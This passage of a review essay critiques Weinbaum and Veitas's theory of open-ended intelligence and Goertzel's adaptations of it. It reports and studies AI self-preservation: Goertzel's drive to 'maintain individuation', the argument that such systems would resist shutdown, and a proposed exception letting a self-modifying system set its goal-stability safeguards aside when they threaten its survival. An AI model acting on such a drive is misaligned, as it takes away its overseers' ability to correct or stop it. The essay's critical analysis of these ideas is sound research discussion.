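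The first row contradicts the text of the paper. Weinbaum and Veitas write that a collection of unrelated agents "achieves the highest operational complexity", but their formula gives it zero. The confusion probably goes back to their December 2014 paper, where they say that independent agents could count as the most complex because they have maximum entropy, but define complexity by mutual information in the same section.

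This affects what F has to do. If complexity meant entropy, it would fall as integration rose (in the example, the two always add up to 4), and F would have to balance them. Multiplying them gives 0 for the independent agents, 4 for the pairs and 3 for the copies, so the pairs rank highest, as the text suggests they should. With the printed formula, multiplying gives 0, 4.67 and 6, and adding gives 0, 4.33 and 5. Both of the simplest choices for F therefore rank the identical copies highest, even though Weinbaum and Veitas describe such a system as redundant. A more complicated F could avoid this, but using entropy is the easier repair.

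The cluster index has problems too. In a population of 100 identical copies, any 11 agents have an integration of 10 bits and share 1 bit with the rest. Their index is therefore 10, which should mark a distinct cluster, though nothing distinguishes them from the other 89. The formula also divides by zero for a matched pair cut off from everything else. Weinbaum and Veitas warn in a footnote that their formulas ignore the different sizes of subsets.

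A better formula would still measure correlation rather than coordination. Four identical copies could all be receiving the same outside signal without influencing one another. Weinbaum and Veitas concede that their measure does not necessarily detect the two-way exchange that coordination requires. They also say that it leaves out what signals mean to the agents, which may be acceptable for neurons but not for people making decisions. They aren't sure that anyone can quantify individuation in general.

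They had no simulation either, and list building one among the tasks for future research. Even a working system might be hard to use, because it is hard to tell what purpose a system will serve while it is still forming. They therefore describe open-ended intelligence as unpredictable in its products and difficult to harness. They suggest studying whether people could guide the process or combine it with ordinary goal-directed methods.

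### Many minds and no world government

Veitas and Weinbaum come closest to AI governance in *A World of Views*, where they imagine a society of humans, AI agents and mixtures of the two, such as companies run partly by software. Each acts on its own worldview, meaning its picture of the world and its values. Veitas and Weinbaum want worldviews to be modular, so that a community can replace one part without giving up the rest, and open enough to exchange parts with rivals. They don't want to give all these agents one system of values.

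They argue for this on grounds of risk. Technology connects everything, so a local failure can spread, as when a rumour crashes a market. Change also speeds up until models built on past experience stop working. They see three possible outcomes: collapse, a forceful attempt to control progress, or abundance. They say society can reach the third only by becoming "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks. Their model is life, because evolution tries many things at once. The failure of one species does little harm, while a successful species passes on what worked to many descendants. In the same way, the crew of a ship lost at sea without a map would do better to send small boats in several directions than to guess the best course.

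Under "distributed social governance", groups with a shared worldview would replace nation states. People and machines could belong to several groups and leave any of them easily. Instead of paying taxes for a government to distribute, they would put their own money or work into the projects they favoured. The main precedent is open-source software such as Apache, which eight programmers started in 1995 and which ran about half of the world's web servers by 2013. Veitas and Weinbaum reject world government as "just another control layer" on top of existing hierarchies.

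In *Living Cognitive Society* (2018), the posted version of a 2017 article, Veitas and Weinbaum apply the same picture to present-day society. They call society a superorganism but say it has "no single locus of control", so their global brain has no central mind. Its members include families and states, but also Wikipedia and Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym under which a group of mathematicians published. They also include decentralized autonomous organizations, networks of software agents that might one day run a business with no humans involved. Veitas and Weinbaum mostly leave the question of how to govern all this to future research, and they admit that such a system is difficult to imagine.

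The argument from evolution works only if failures stay small, but Veitas and Weinbaum themselves point out that a person with fairly modest means could build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent. If many independent groups experiment and nobody has the authority to stop any of them, one group's failure could destroy the others too. Evolution is a poor guide for a single species such as humans, because most species have died out even though life has survived its disasters.

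They answer that abundance will remove most reasons to fight. That doesn't help with accidents, or with a powerful AI system whose goals are incompatible with everyone else's, however rich they are. Society would also have to survive until abundance arrived. They grant that their vision does not promise "a peaceful and safe world for every individual". They say it safeguards the continued expansion of intelligence and the resulting affluence, which is much less than most people would ask of a plan for governing AI.

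### Veitas's thesis

Four years after the 2015 paper called for a simulation, Veitas submitted a thesis in which he tried to turn the theory into software. Weinbaum sat on his advisory committee and on his examining committee, whose other members included Goertzel, Lenartowicz and Nowé. The Yuri Milner Foundation and the SingularityNET Foundation, which belongs to Goertzel's AI network, funded the work.

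Veitas combines two existing techniques. In the actor model, a program consists of many independent processes, called actors, that communicate only by sending messages. In graph computing, data consists of points and the links between them, and a program explores it by moving along the links. In his design, every actor is also a point in a graph. Each actor stores a list of its own links, and no map of the whole graph exists.

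An actor explores this network by sending a message containing directions. In the thesis's example, the directions are to follow dirt roads to outposts and then bridges to towns, and each actor checks only its own links. The first actor has three dirt roads to outposts and sends a copy of the message down each. Two of the outposts have no bridge, so the search ends there. The third has bridges to three towns, which are the result.

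Some messages leave behind new links, which determine where later messages can go. This is the alternation of structure and operation from Simondon's transduction, in a form that a computer can run. Actors that keep working together become a lasting part of the graph, which is Veitas's version of an assemblage. He calls the method stigmergic computing, after stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as the scent trails of ants.

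Veitas acknowledges the difficulties of decentralization. Search engines started with no special position on the web and grew into enormous hubs. Hubs make a network easier to search, but they also make it vulnerable to targeted attacks and may reduce its diversity. He wants hubs to form and dissolve as needed. He also accepts that software nobody can observe or influence has no practical value, so his framework includes a separate engine for monitoring and analysis.

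Veitas built OfferNets, a preliminary implementation that models a decentralized economy. Participants have things to offer and things they want, and the program searches for cycles in which each participant gives something to the next and the last gives to the first. In simulations, Veitas compared centralized with decentralized processes and examined how search depth, the shape of the network and the number of links affected the search.

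This tests decentralized search more than open-ended intelligence. Veitas chose the task of finding exchanges, and the participants had their offers and wants from the start. A direct test would start with agents that have no particular wants and check whether they develop any that the programmer did not give them.

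## Ben Goertzel's use of Weinbaum's ideas

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who helped organize AGI as a research field, has made more use of Weinbaum's theory than any other AI researcher. In the May 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira introduces him as the leader of SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference. SingularityNET builds a network with no central owner for running AI on computers around the world. OpenCog Hyperon, Goertzel's main AGI project, is an open-source framework that combines logical reasoning, neural networks and programs that evolve by variation and selection.

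Goertzel had already co-edited the book containing *A World of Views* when he and Weinbaum spoke at the same workshop in 2015. The AGI Society and members of the Global Brain Institute organized the *Workshop on Synthetic Cognitive Development and Integrated-Distributed Agency (IDA)*, held in Berlin on the last day of that year's AGI conference, AGI-15. According to the programme, Weinbaum gave the keynote on open-ended intelligence. Goertzel spoke on Offer Networks, his proposal for using AI to build an economy without money. Veitas's OfferNets program probably came from this proposal.

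That December, in *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) contrasted Weinbaum and Veitas's theory with the warnings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. In 2016 he co-edited the conference proceedings that included Weinbaum and Veitas's short paper.

Goertzel's fullest treatment of the theory is the essay *Open-Ended Motivations*. He posted it on 13 August 2021 and announced it to a mailing list the same day in *AGI discussion group, Aug 13 7:30AM Pacific* (Goertzel, 2021). In it, he calls Weinbaum's thesis one of the more interesting contributions ever made to the theory of general intelligence. He thinks Weinbaum gets much closer to the crux of the subject than Marcus Hutter does, although Hutter's work is more technical.

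He extended the comparison in a 2022 talk. In the abstract, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel — Open Ended vs Closed Minded Conceptions of Superintelligence* (2022), he says the open-ended conception of superintelligence is more desirable and more realistic than the conception of a machine obsessed with optimizing one function. Goertzel has a stake in the comparison. In the 2021 essay he predicts that networks like SingularityNET will tend to produce open-ended systems, and companies and governments closed-ended ones.

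In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) quote a talk in which Goertzel recalls that early in his career he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Weinbaum made him less attached to that definition and more willing to accept that general intelligence may not have a crisp one. Although Goertzel praises Weinbaum's theory, he also describes it as "partly impressionistic and not fully scientifically/mathematically rigorous".

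Neither Weinbaum nor Veitas is among the paper's fourteen authors. Weinbaum's part in Goertzel's work is best described as intellectual influence. Veitas has had a more practical connection, since the SingularityNET Foundation helped fund his thesis.

### Individuation becomes survival

In the 2021 essay, Goertzel warns that he is putting the theory in his own words. He describes an open-ended intelligence as a system with two drives. One is individuation, by which he means surviving as a distinct system in an uncertain world with limited resources. The other is self-transcendence, or growing into something the earlier system could not have understood.

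Goertzel uses Weinbaum's main term, individuation, to mean how an existing individual stays in existence rather than how an individual comes to exist. His version makes the preservation of identity a basic value, which is the enactivist position that Weinbaum and Veitas rejected in 2015. It also starts with an existing system, so it leaves out Weinbaum's original question of how such a system arises. That makes the theory easier for engineers to use, since they have to start by building something.

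Goertzel simplifies transduction in a similar way. His "transductive chain" is a series of complete systems, each of which turns itself into the next with only a crude idea of what the next will be like. Weinbaum's chain can start before any complete systems exist.

In the Hyperon paper and the 2026 debate, Goertzel presents the two drives as Weinbaum's view, without the earlier caveat. Anyone who knows the theory only through Goertzel will probably think individuation means self-preservation.

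### A formal sketch

Goertzel has also tried to make the theory more precise, though he thinks any formal version can only be partial. He starts with an observer, which serves only to fix a point of view and need not be a mind. The observer picks out a system S(1) from its surroundings, then S(2), S(3) and so on, forming a chain in which each system counts as a continuation of the one before. The chain's environment consists of the outside systems that interact with it. Goertzel judges the chain's intelligence by how complex the environment and the interactions are, reasoning that a system must be intelligent to persist amid such complexity. For systems that split or merge, he replaces the chain with a branching network.

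Goal-seeking becomes a special case in which an observer interested in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) ranks chains by how much reward they collect. This relates the two conceptions of intelligence more clearly than Weinbaum and Veitas did when they called theirs "complementary".

However, the sketch doesn't measure self-transcendence. A chain of near-identical systems scores as well as a chain full of transformations if both deal with equally complex environments in equally complex ways. For example, a lineage of gut bacteria might score very well. The score also depends on what the observer accepts as a continuation, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas wanted individuality not to depend on an observer at all. If a firm goes bankrupt and a rival buys its name and keeps half of its staff, one observer could say that the firm survived and another that it died.

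### Motivation without a fixed reward

Most AI systems that learn from experience try to maximize expected reward, which is an average over the ways an action might turn out. An action that would gain 10 points in half of the possible scenarios and lose 10 in the other half averages zero, the same as an action that never has any effect. Goertzel wants the system to remember both sets of scenarios, because comparing them might lead it to redefine the action or the reward. He says that in OpenCog the reward function can be part of the system's knowledge, so the system can revise it through reasoning. He still considers expected reward useful, but thinks the system should adapt it to each context.

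This leaves the question of what guides the revisions. Goertzel allows that there may be no top-level motivation, only goals that form and dissolve, which would be close to Weinbaum's view. But he prefers to propose two goals:

- G0: maintain individuation, and self-transcend.
- G1: enable G0 for all systems.

Goertzel thinks G0 contradicts itself, because a system that changes radically puts its own survival at risk. He therefore suggests using paraconsistent logic. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so one contradiction makes a whole set of beliefs useless. Paraconsistent logic blocks that inference, so a growing mind could treat "Future me is the same as past me" as both true and false.

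The example doesn't need a special logic. Someone who keeps their memories but changes their interests is the same in one respect and different in another, which is not a contradiction. G0 describes a trade-off, which ordinary decision-making methods can handle. Goertzel wants to keep conflicting evidence about actions, and paraconsistent logic may be more useful there.

G0 and G1 are also goals that a designer has chosen in advance. They are much vaguer than "win at Go", but Weinbaum and Veitas objected to given goals in general. Another problem is that G1 doesn't follow from G0, because a system could pursue its own survival and growth without aiming to help anything else survive or grow.

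### What Hyperon implements

Goertzel and colleagues say that Hyperon is "intended" as an open-ended intelligence. MeTTa, a programming language designed for self-modifying programs, is the feature of Hyperon's design that best fits the theory. Goertzel's team has used it to build an agent called OmegaClaw, which combines a large language model with a lasting symbolic memory. Goertzel tells Shapira that a user can suggest that OmegaClaw improve its own memory or reasoning, and it can rewrite the relevant code during the conversation. It has sometimes broken itself this way, so it now tries changes on a clone first. In May 2026 it had no sophisticated goal system, and Goertzel expected to add one by the end of the summer.

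The closest thing to an implementation of the two drives is a design from June 2026. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, use a framework called MetaMo, in which individuation and transcendence are "overgoals" that sit above an agent's ordinary goals. They don't cite Weinbaum, but the two drives are the ones Goertzel elsewhere credits to him. After each exchange with a user, the agent updates its motivational state x, which includes its goals and its current needs:

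$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\,x_t + \alpha_t\,x_t^*$$

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0(1 - g_{Ind}) + \beta_0\,g_{Trans}$$

Here x* is the new state that the latest exchange calls for, and α is the fraction of the way the agent moves towards it. The two g terms are the strengths of the overgoals, and α₀ and β₀ are constants. Suppose both constants are 0.4. If individuation is at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1, α is 0.08 and the agent moves 8% of the way. If individuation is at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.8, it moves 64% of the way.

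In these equations, the two drives control how quickly the agent changes but don't produce new kinds of goals. The designers choose the agent's basic needs, such as competence, affiliation and reducing uncertainty. In one of the two example agents, a meditation guide, individuation just means keeping a stable role and style.

MetaMo also requires that differences between motivational states shrink from one cycle to the next, apart from a small allowance. This stops minor disturbances from growing, but it also makes the effects of early accidents fade, whereas in Weinbaum's transduction an early accident can determine what forms later. Mikeda and Goertzel haven't yet fully connected this guarantee to the rule their agent uses to choose actions, and they describe their work as a partly formalized design, not "a complete implemented system".

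### The paperclip argument

Goertzel's best-known application of the theory is to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it to illustrate how a very capable AI could destroy humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. In the 2021 essay, Goertzel replies that people find the idea plausible only because they assume that a system and its goals are separate. He argues that no open-ended intelligence would fill the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy its own individuation.

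He then concedes that such a machine is not "necessarily impossible", but he would call it "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" instead of a general intelligence. An atom bomb is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The argument is about which word to use for a paperclip maximizer, and it does not settle whether someone could build one or how much harm it would do.

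The argument is weak even as a claim about open-ended intelligences. A paperclip maximizer would have good reason to preserve itself until it had used up everything else, since it couldn't make paperclips otherwise. It would also have reason to redesign itself radically if that helped. It could satisfy both parts of G0 until the last step, long after humans were gone, and only G1 would stop it earlier.

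Goertzel's account of open-ended intelligence also conflicts with what he wrote in 2015. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that most advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves, because a system can rarely achieve its goals if it no longer exists. Goertzel objected that self-preservation might be a human or biological idea that superintelligences would outgrow. In 2021, however, he made survival one of the two drives of every open-ended intelligence. If this later view is right, these systems will have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of Bostrom and Omohundro's main worries.

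Goertzel has a better argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel thinks this may be true but matters little, because people will build, teach and work with an AI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and its goals will develop along with the rest of it. In 2015 he therefore thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would end up with such a stupid goal.

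This is a claim about probability, and evidence could support or undermine it. But Goertzel doesn't think good goals come automatically with intelligence. He tells Shapira that he has tried and failed to convince himself that an AI with bad values would develop good ones. He also worries that people who want wealth or power will build the first AGI. He advises making compassion a top-level goal and then raising the system well. That is sensible, but it relies on designers choosing the right goal at the start, as more conventional approaches to AI safety often do.

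### Weinbaum on AI risk

Goertzel's 2015 essay includes a statement of Weinbaum's own, somewhat different view, which Weinbaum gave him after the Berlin conference. Weinbaum said he developed the theory in significant part to find a sane path to human-level AI and beyond. He called the orthogonality thesis "a deeply flawed understanding of the nature of intelligence", because competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other".

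He agreed that there was a very dangerous path for advanced AI, but he thought the danger came from a narrow approach to the science of intelligence that treats intelligent agents as tools and imposes goals on them from outside. He compared this to slavery and said that such stories have no happy ending.

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how they develop. Competence and goals could shape each other as a system develops and still end up in a combination that is terrible for people. An empire's military skill and its appetite for conquest, for instance, can grow together. The slavery comparison also has a gap. Enslaved people already had wishes of their own, which their owners overrode. Weinbaum would need to show, among other things, that an AI system has such wishes before its designers train it.

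### Goals that nobody can foresee

In the 2021 essay, Goertzel writes that an observer can often work out afterwards what goals an open-ended intelligence was pursuing, but that predicting its goals after an episode of self-transcendence will generally be impossible or infeasible. If so, nobody can check beforehand that the new goals will be compatible with human life. A system that starts out kind could stop being kind, and it could predict this no better than its designers could.

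In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) addresses this problem by proposing "metagoals", which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. One kind is meant to keep those goals stable, and the other lets them change gradually. He doesn't expect fixed rules, unchangeable code or AI guardians to constrain an advanced system, because the system could work around them or persuade someone to remove them.

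The mathematics of the stable kind relies on contraction, meaning that each change is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion. If the first round of self-modification shifts the system's goals by 1 unit, and each later round shifts them by at most 90% as much as the one before, the total shift can never exceed 10 units. The goals are then guaranteed to settle down, though possibly somewhere bad, and 10 units may be too far. Gradual change has no such limit, so a system that shifts its goals by 1 unit per round could be 1,000 units away after 1,000 rounds.

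Goertzel says he can offer better odds but no guarantees. He suggests that a system could combine the two kinds of metagoal and switch between them. If neither seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. This exception is worrying because an attempt to shut the system down would threaten its survival, so the safeguards could lapse just when people had decided that something was wrong.

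By 2026, Goertzel had convinced himself mathematically that a system well above human level could keep beneficial goals while modifying itself. Such a system might be able to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had no comparable proof for systems at roughly human level, which are less able to model themselves. He told Shapira that he worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.
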